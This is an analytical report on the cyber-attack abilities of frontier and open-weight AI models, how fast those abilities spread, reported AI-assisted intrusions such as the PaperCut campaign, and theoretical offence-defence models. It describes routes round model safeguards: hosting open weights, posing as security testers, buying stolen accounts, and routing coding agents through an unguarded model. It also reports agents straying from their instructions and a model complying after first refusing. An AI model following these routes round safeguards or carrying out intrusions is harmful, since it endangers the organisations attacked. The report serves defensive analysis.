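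A test against active defenders would be more informative than another perfect score on an undefended network. In May 2026 AISI said it was adding active defences to its ranges, but Zero Energy still had no one responding to attacks. The closest equivalent in Irregular's tests is a group of evasion tasks within a suite of 22 short challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, but this is weak evidence about evasion because both unsolved challenges could have been evasion tasks. Solving a challenge at least once is also a generous standard, since a model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A real intruder may not get ten attempts, because a failed one could alert the defenders.

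### Safeguards switched off

AISI tested the models without the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. This was the right choice for finding out what the models can do, but the results do not show how much help a criminal with an ordinary subscription would get. OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users and monitors them.

How much this reduces the danger depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber-attack jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack needs a long series of requests, so a single refusal may interrupt it, but an attacker can rephrase the request and try again until OpenAI notices the account. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a real attacker may be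 more inventive or less patient than its testers.

Safeguards also matter less once users can remove them, and Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

### A network without people in it

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to search through. But it has no real users or forgotten old equipment, so they also had none of the careless employees and neglected servers that real attackers rely on. It also has no cloud services, which AISI noted is unusual today, so the result transfers poorly to organisations whose logins and security tools run in the cloud.

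Two details made the network easier to attack. The testers had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked updates issued from September 2026 onwards, though many real companies are further behind than that.

Other limits of the test probably hid some of the models' ability. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. According to Thesis9, AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair reading of the models' skill, but not of what they could do to a defended company, where a security team might stop them altogether.

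Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying important barriers remain between success in a controlled test and effective use by real adversaries. Haigh also warned against treating the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he suggested that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices NCSC commonly sees. AISI's tests can't be used to estimate that share, because none of its ranges is a sample of ordinary companies.

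## How soon do attackers get what the strongest models can do?

The public cannot get the unguarded Astra models that AISI tested, so the danger to real companies depends partly on how soon attackers can get comparable ones. Abilities spread from the first models that have them to cheaper, open or less guarded ones, a process called diffusion. This happens by several routes at once, which suit different attackers.

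### Routes to the attacker

Open-weight releases are the most direct way for attackers to get advanced capabilities. In 2026 the leading open-weight models on cyber tests were Z.ai's GLM series, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, all from Chinese companies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards. Often the models have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Open-weight models suit states and organised criminal groups, which have the engineers and hardware to run a large model and good reason to hide their work from its developer.

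Developers of cheaper models can also imitate stronger ones through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation about Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable. Nobody has publicly proved either claim.

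Distillation may copy hacking skill badly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so anyone distilling its models would collect few good answers to them. That would explain why Kimi K3 does worse at writing exploits than on general tests, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to a December 2025 model overall, but similar to a more recent one, from February 2026, in cyber skill. Either GLM-5.2 owes little to distillation, or distillation passes on more hacking skill than The Decoder's explanation implies. Few attackers would distil a model themselves, but they all benefit when a company does so and releases the result.

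Attackers who want the strongest model today usually have to use one that its developer hosts. A security tester and a criminal may make the same request, so a criminal can pose as a tester. Criminals can also buy stolen accounts, or accounts opened under false names, from illicit resellers. Safeguards sometimes fail even without any deception. R&D World reports that Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, saw Mythos Preview refuse a request and then comply after an unrelated change to its working environment.

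Attackers who bypass the safeguards on a publicly sold model can use its abilities without any lag. But the developer can read the logs, repair the safeguard and ban the account, so this route suits attackers who need strength more than secrecy, or who can't run a large model themselves. A model restricted to vetted users is harder to reach, though Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that even restricted models can leak or be copied.

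Skilled attackers can also get more from a model they already have by building better tools around it, as Cloudflare did for defence. When its engineers asked a capable model to find flaws in a large body of code, a single session covered a fraction of one percent of it. They got useful results by running about fifty narrow searches in parallel and having a different model try to disprove each finding. A patient criminal group could build something similar and put a new model into it every few months.

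### Falling prices

Low prices matter most to criminals who attack many victims for modest sums. Zhuo and colleagues argue that such attackers do not need an expert model, because they can afford to fail often if each attempt is cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

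Suppose a successful break-in earns a criminal $1,000 and each attempt costs as much as one of these tasks. At $12.50 per attempt, the criminal breaks even with one success in 80 attempts. At $0.28, one success in about 3,570 is enough. Real criminals have other costs, such as collecting the money without getting caught, so the gain is smaller than this.

The saving also depends on which models are compared. In spring 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test. The saving was large again when the company Vals later compared a DeepSeek model with a stronger one, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack on a simulated network cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with the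 DeepSeek model. DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for Daybreak, an OpenAI model that only trusted partners can use. The models were following multi-step instructions, which may be easier than planning an attack.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

UK AISI estimated that, overall, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the strongest closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that call for ten years' experience. It then found closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between release dates. It also ran both models ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

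Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged the strongest closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The estimate is for general ability, measured with an index that combines many tests.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
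|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
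| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders | – | 4 months |

The range of four to seven months slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not itself at the frontier. But UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

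UK AISI also warned against reading too much into the estimate. The tests covered only cyber skill, so they don't measure the lag in other fields such as biology. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Most importantly, the models that the open-weight models matched date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead. UK AISI said its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

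The trends also differ. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI found that the general lag had grown slightly, from an average of three months in its previous estimate. Both findings could be right, since they cover different abilities and average over different models.

Epoch AI's figure may be too low because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. The analysis *How far behind are open models* estimates that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. That would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight, which is what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro using some tests that are not public. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was only about two months behind. A lag that a developer reports for its own model is best read as a minimum.

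### After the July estimate

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. How far it lags behind the strongest models depends heavily on the measure, so a single figure would hide large differences. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview first did so. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. On a test of exploit writing with 41 recent browser flaws, it never achieved the most severe outcome, full control of the target program, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

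Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that it crosses the threshold set by Mythos Preview "by all measures", which would mean a lag of four to five months. GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests, where it completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, so its average success rate was at most 23%. Irregular called this its best result for an open-weight model and compared it with a progression it had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. That could mean a lag of about eight months.

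Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had memorised a lot of public code. In a test of finding flaws planted in open-source programs, recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Closed models also recall memorised code, so scores on open-source code may overstate the skill of both kinds of model. If open-weight models rely on memory more than closed models do, the true lag is longer than such tests suggest.

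GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a developer can improve an open-weight model. Z.ai announced it two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that every gain over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, meaning further training of a base model it already had.

### What four to seven months is worth

The lag is easier to picture as a difference in skill. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can manage doubles every 4.7 months. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is d, the leading closed model can manage tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the leading open-weight one:

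- for a lag of four months, 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8
- for a lag of seven months, 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

If the best closed model can do a job that takes a human expert two hours, the best open-weight model can do one that takes the expert between 43 and 67 minutes.

These numbers are only an illustration. UK AISI inferred the lag from success rates rather than measuring it in task length, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the 4.7-month trend. If the doubling time has since fallen to three months, the same lag gives a factor of 2.5 to 5. Closed models would then be pulling further ahead in skill even though the lag in months had not changed. A model with half the task length is also not half as dangerous, because if the flaw an attacker needs takes 40 minutes to exploit, both models can do it.

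### The three-to-five-month window

In May 2026 Lee Klarich, chief technology officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated that organisations had "a narrow three-to-five-month window" to get ahead of attackers before AI-driven exploits became "the new norm". According to R&D World, he said testing had convinced him that the models' abilities were not overstated.

By Klarich's estimate, the window would have closed between mid-August and mid-October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held its weights back for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So many critical vulnerabilities became public in October, including some in the developer platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". Klarich's timing looks good, and it was bolder than the official view. Andrew Strait, a senior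 AISI official, said in June that open-source models might be five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026).

It is harder to say that he was right. Klarich did not define "the new norm", and a flood of disclosures shows that people are finding flaws, often to fix them. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and benefits when customers think time is short. Its early access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber made Klarich better informed than most outsiders, but they could not check what he had seen.

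A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change. By 30 October he largely stood by this, but admitted he was nervous. He also distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and said only the first had happened.

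OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By the same method, a lag of four to seven months would bring a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027. This is consistent with the view of NCSC's Peter Haigh, who expects such models to appear during 2027. UK AISI's warning about jumps applies here too, because Astra was also a jump.

### The lag or the level?

Four to seven months is very little time for an organisation that has to replace equipment or rewrite software. A hospital that sets its budget once a year could read about a new ability and face criminals using it before it had money to respond.

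But even a short lag helps defenders who can act within it. A software maker with early access to a strong model can find and fix flaws in its own code before attackers can search for them with open-weight models of similar ability. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese technology companies that had no access. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, though Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes.

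Open-weight releases also help defenders who never had early access. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A shorter lag therefore gets good defensive tools to companies outside the vetted groups sooner.

For some defenders, the lag between the strongest models and those attackers can use matters more than the absolute level of skill. It matters most to the makers of browsers, operating systems and other widely used software, because they are racing attackers to find the same undiscovered flaws. If they have already searched their code with a better model, attackers using a weaker one a few months later should find less.

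Most organisations, such as a small company with an old server and unpatched software, need to know whether attackers' models are good enough to break in. How much better the newest closed model is makes no difference to them. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if directed to and given initial access. Any protection the lag had given such companies was gone by the summer of 2026.

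The level therefore matters more for most organisations, and a longer lag would only postpone the problem. If the lag doubled, to between eight and fourteen months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would still arrive between May and November 2027.

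## What have attackers done with AI so far?

By the summer of 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had concluded that an open-weight model could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once someone had got it inside. Evidence of what attackers have done is patchier, because victims usually see only what happens on their own systems. A server's records may show hundreds of requests in a minute, but not whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent chose them.

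There is often far better evidence that a reported "AI attack" happened than that AI carried out much of it.

| Attack | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that AI did much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, disclosed in November 2025 | One company's claim (Anthropic) | One company's claim (Anthropic) |
| Attacks on more than 200 organisations by the group Vapor Panda | One company's claim (CrowdStrike) | One company's claim (CrowdStrike) |
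| Break-ins through PaperCut printing software, August and September 2026 | Investigators watched the attacker's systems | Investigators recovered the attacker's project files |
| Attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, November 2026 | The victim confirmed it | The government inferred it from the attack's speed and nature |

### One company's word

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported "AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025), the company said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to target about 30 organisations in fields including technology, finance and chemicals. In Anthropic's account, Claude did the reconnaissance, developed exploits and extracted data, with very little human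 involvement. The figure of 30 counts the organisations targeted, not those breached.

The most doubtful claim is that humans did so little of the work. An AI developer can read the requests its model receives and the answers it gives, but it can't see a hacker choosing victims, testing a tool on another computer or reading the stolen files afterwards. Anthropic was therefore well placed to judge Claude's share of the work but would tend to underestimate the humans' share.

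Another reason for caution is AISI's 16-minute time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released that September. Spying on dozens of organisations takes far longer. The hackers could have split the work into small tasks and let the model retry the ones it failed, but then somebody had to plan the split. That fits heavy automation better than it fits an AI running the operation.

Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, but it also had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards, so its interests don't show whether its account is accurate. It is easy to believe that Claude did much of the technical work, and later cases have made it easier. Outsiders can't check the rest of the account because they can't inspect the records behind it.

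The security company CrowdStrike made a similar claim about Vapor Panda, a group linked to China. According to ITPro, CrowdStrike said the group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. "Support" could mean anything from drafting messages to carrying out the break-ins. Ukrainian authorities had stronger evidence for their finding that LameHug, malware linked to the Russian group APT28, used a language model to generate its attack commands. Other analysts with a copy of the malware can check this finding, but it shows only that AI did one job within the attack.

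### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to track and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 it published a notice about flaws in two of its products. Four days later someone began using that notice to develop a worldwide attack campaign.

GreyNoise, a security company that runs a network of internet sensors to attract attackers, had been watching the operator's internet address since early July, when it was already a source of attacks on other companies' equipment. GreyNoise thinks the operator was probably a Russian speaker. Its timeline is unusually precise:

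| Time since the operator began | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Operator sets up an empty workspace and downloads PaperCut's notice |
| 1 h 20 min | The software asks the operator for permission to continue |
| 1 h 25 min | A scanning tool finds 462 possible targets |
| 3 h 55 min | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 6 h 15 min | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 17 h 45 min | Agents launch the main campaign and break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
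| 32 h 30 min | More than 223 systems compromised |
| 49 h | Last recorded break-in, with at least 440 systems compromised |

Hundreds of agents did the work, running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The operator had connected Codex to a DeepSeek model, so the safeguards in OpenAI's own models did not apply. GreyNoise does not say which DeepSeek model it was. It was probably an open-weight one, though the operator may have paid someone else to host it.

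A second security firm, Blackpoint Cyber, examined files that the operator left behind. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, describes AI assistance throughout the project, in managing the campaign as well as in writing code. The operator's software kept a record between sessions of what was finished, what was blocked and what to do next. At first the files looked like ordinary vulnerability research, and only later like a campaign.

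The human role was small but not trivial. The operator chose to break in through PaperCut, had the equipment ready, and supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China. The campaign still hit 20 systems in eight of those countries, including nine systems in South Africa and one in China. GreyNoise treats this as agents straying from their instructions, though it is not certain why. An error in the free database that the operator used to match internet addresses to countries would have had the same result.

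The most striking figure in the timeline, eleven organisations in 26 seconds, is weak evidence about AI. The operator had hundreds of sessions running at once, and an ordinary script with a working exploit can also attack many machines in parallel. The four hours between an empty workspace and the first real break-in are stronger evidence. So is what happened on the second afternoon, when a bug was found and fixed automatically while the agents went on collecting login details. A script would have stopped or kept failing until a person looked at it.

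GreyNoise identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries and found others that it could not name. Nearly half of the compromised systems (204 of 440) were in the education sector, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's typical customers. The agents stole login details from 280 systems but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations.

That is about 3% of the identified victims. Nobody knows how many of the other 383 organisations would have held out, because the operator had not followed up every break-in when GreyNoise last looked. GreyNoise attributes the low share partly to ordinary protection, and a Cloudflare web firewall blocked at least one attempt. Where the agents did gain full control, they took between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school.

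The purpose of the campaign is also unknown. The operator may have meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to other criminals, but GreyNoise worked with incident response firms to warn the victims before any of these happened. The attack got through the early stages of an intrusion very quickly but, as far as anyone has reported, did not reach its final objective.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

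The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and took a range of online services down as a precaution. That Saturday it confirmed that the attack was deliberate and described it as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). It said there was no evidence that the attackers had compromised personal details, and it kept paying pensions and benefits as normal.

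The claim about AI came two days later, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). He also mentioned the findings of that weekend's investigation, according to *Βρετανία* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, which drew on British media. The government has not published those findings or named any AI tool, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly warns against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding.

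Speed alone would not show that an attack used AI. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program that did not use AI, infected most vulnerable computers within about ten minutes. How strongly speed suggests AI depends on how common AI-assisted attacks already are. If half of all attacks on government departments used AI, and 80% of those were this fast compared with 40% of the rest, the chance that a fast attack used AI would be (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 67%. If only a fifth of attacks used AI, the chance would be about 33%.

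Burnham may well be right, since investigators working inside the DWP's systems will have had more evidence than speed alone. TecnoAndroid's *Attacco informatico al DWP*, the latest account, reports that the DWP had restored only Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and that nobody knew who the attackers were or how they got in. Nobody can say what AI contributed until someone establishes how they got in. The damage so far was mostly disruption, some of it caused by the DWP's own precautions. Politis reports that the department assigned 600 extra staff to its telephone lines.

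### Testing tools turned to attack

Two days before the DWP noticed its intruder, NCSC warned that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", which are ready-made agents equipped with hacking tools. Security companies built them for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

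The program NCSC saw most was Artex, which Martin says was reportedly also behind an incident at the European Commission. Attackers combine such programs with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers, so they don't need to develop anything themselves.

AI-driven attacks in the UK have taken some services offline and compromised some systems, and they are faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems among the usual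 openings, none of which a supplier's update would close.

These reports come from many victims, through an agency that handles incidents directly, so they are better evidence than a single company's claim. It is still hard to estimate the number of AI-assisted attacks from them. Burnham said that NCSC received more reports of such attacks in November alone than in the previous six months combined. As far as Politis reports, he gave no totals, so November could have had 300 reports against 250 or four against three. Victims who had just read NCSC's warning would also have been quicker to describe an attack as AI-assisted. The intelligence firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running programs of this type, but legitimate testers use them too, and the count doesn't distinguish testers from attackers.

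### Why incident counts can't show what AI caused

NCSC's annual figures look as if they contradict its warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the older ones:

| Year to 31 August | Reports to NCSC | Needed its support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

In the latest year, reports rose by 6%, but incidents that needed the NCSC's support fell by 21% and the most serious incidents fell by 61%. Over the same period, AI models became far better at hacking. According to techUK, the NCSC found that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

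Dates partly explain the contradiction. The review year ended on 31 August 2026, the day the PaperCut operator set up that empty workspace, and the rise that NCSC described began in September. Nearly all of the autumn's alarming events will therefore appear in the next review.

The finding about new classes of attack is also narrower than it sounds, because attackers can do more harm by using known methods against many more targets. Organisations that used to get away with weak security are worse off as a result. GreyNoise's account and the NCSC's notice both describe this kind of change.

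The fall from 204 serious incidents to 80 may not be real. In April 2026 NCSC's Richard Horne said the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the rate had held fairly steady since October (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). Four a week from mid-October to the start of April comes to 96, more than the 80 the review gives for the whole year. NCSC must have counted differently on the two occasions, so it is unsafe to draw conclusions about AI, or much else, from the fall.

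Even perfect counts would not isolate the effect of AI, because the number of incidents depends on defences as well as attacks. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in a year and 1% succeed, which gives 100 incidents. The next year, AI doubles the attempts to 20,000, while better security cuts the success rate to 0.5%. There are again 100 incidents, so AI appears to have made no difference, although there would have been only 50 without it.

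Counting only the attacks that used AI errs in the other direction, by overstating AI's effect. Attackers adopt useful software like everyone else, so the share of attacks involving AI would rise even if it helped them very little. Some of those attacks would have happened anyway. Criminals had broken in through PaperCut's software before, and some of those intrusions led to extortion.

Severity thresholds also leave out many attacks. The PaperCut campaign compromised 59 systems in the UK and gained full control of three networks there. A school losing control of its network is serious, but it would be unlikely to count as a nationally significant incident. If AI mainly makes it easier to attack small organisations, a count of the gravest incidents would be least likely to show the effect.

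A better measure would compare the same interval across attacks, for example the time human crews in earlier campaigns took to get from a supplier's notice to a first victim, against the PaperCut operator's four hours. Investigators need the attacker's records as well as the victim's to make that comparison, and they usually get the attacker's only when the attacker is careless.

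## In theory, does the spread of these capabilities favour attackers or defenders?

Incident counts reflect changes in security as well as the effect of AI, so researchers have also tried to work out in theory whether attackers or defenders should gain more as both get better tools. They call the relative advantage of the two sides the offence-defence balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the idea in 1978 to explain when rival states are likely to fight. Where attacking is easy, each state has more to fear from the others and more reason to strike first.

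### What the balance measures

A common rule of thumb in land warfare is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, turned this kind of rule into two measures that also work for computer attacks. The first is the ratio of the defender's spending to the minimum an attacker must spend to expect a given result. If a company spends £1 million on security and an attacker must spend at least £250,000 to expect one successful break-in, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio means attacking is easier. The second measure is the result an attacker should expect when each side spends a given amount, such as the number of break-ins if both spend £1 million.

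The balance between attack and defence can change simply because both sides spend more. Earlier writers often assumed a constant ratio between the cost of a defence and the cost of overcoming it, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million should just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe saw no reason to assume this. A wall along half a border does little good because invaders can walk round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

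People in cyber security use the term "offence-defence balance" more loosely. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists several meanings, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far a small state can threaten a large one, and how much inconvenience security causes (having to remember thirty passwords, for instance). These can conflict. A bank that spends heavily on security and loses almost nothing suggests that attackers have the advantage by the first meaning and defenders by the second. Spending is also very hard to measure. In earlier work, Lohn and others showed that estimates of what attacks cost differ by a factor of a million.

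Lohn concluded that a single definition of the balance between attackers and defenders is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that even a good one would do little to show which side is ahead. Governments want to move the balance towards defence whoever is ahead, so the useful question is whether and how AI shifts it. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would affect each. He also examined 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He found 44 likely effects of AI, some favouring attackers and others defenders, but reached no overall answer and called his evaluations preliminary.

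Asking how AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders avoids the decades-old argument about which side had the advantage to begin with. We still need to choose a measure, because AI could make attackers succeed more often while making each success worth less.

### Why attackers might gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides put more effort into finding zero-days, and their answer depends on flaws being finite. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D. The attacker can use only the flaws it has found and the defender has not, so it can expect

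S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

usable flaws. The first part is the number the attacker finds, and the second is the share the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found (average) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use almost everything they find. As both search more thoroughly, defenders will already have found more of the flaws that attackers find, until attackers have none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They argued that better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more searching, so automation would probably help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run,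 other things being equal.

To keep the model simple, they assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The basic pattern survived when they relaxed these assumptions in an appendix, for example by letting extra effort bring diminishing returns. The model also has a less obvious assumption, that a flaw stops being usable the moment the defender finds it, as though fixing it took no time.

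The pattern does not hold for every kind of conflict. For missiles fired at a warship, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected more spending on both sides to favour the attacker throughout, because some missiles always get past the defences and the ship can't fill the air with interceptors. Defenders gain in the long run only if they can cover every point of attack. They could conceivably do this for the flaws in one program, but it is much harder for deceptive messages, which the model leaves out, because attackers can always find more people to deceive.

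Even for software, the point at which extra effort starts to favour defenders may be far away. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. If so, there are so many flaws that both sides have barely started, finding them does defenders little good, and extra effort mainly helps attackers. The best study Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported Rescorla but didn't settle the matter, and its data came from human researchers. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about Claude Mythos Preview, predicts that AI will change this. It argues that a shortage of labour has limited the search for flaws and that AI will make the search much more thorough, so that finding zero-days eventually favours defenders. It expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult first, because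 patches reach users slowly.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the condition that companies must invest in defence. In the table, both sides always make the same effort. But if attackers find five flaws and the defender looks for none, attackers can use all five, and searching harder only leaves the defender worse off.

### A race for one flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out how long a fix takes. A toy model can include that delay, though the numbers here are invented and illustrate only how the parts interact.

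Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a rate of *a* times a year, so they take 1/*a* years on average. Defenders find it at rate *d* and then need time *f* to write the fix and get it installed. The attackers win if they find the flaw before the fix is installed.

The defenders therefore have to do two things. They must find the flaw first, which happens with probability d/(a + d), and the attackers must then fail to find it while the fix is under way, which happens with probability e^(−af). So

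P(attacker wins) = 1 − [d/(a + d)] × e^(−af)

Suppose attackers and defenders would each take a year on average to find a flaw, and a fix takes a tenth of a year (about 37 days). Attackers then find the flaw before it is fixed 55% of the time. If AI makes both sides search ten times faster but fixes take as long as before, that figure rises to 82%, although neither side has gained on the other at searching. If fixes also become ten times faster, it returns to 55%.

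This is because 37 days used to be short compared with the year attackers needed, but is now as long as the average time they need. Faster searching by defenders can't solve this alone, because attackers would still win 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of the time even if defenders found every flaw instantly. If only defenders searched ten times faster, while attackers still needed a year, attackers would win 18% of the time. This is the main theoretical reason for giving defenders strong models first.

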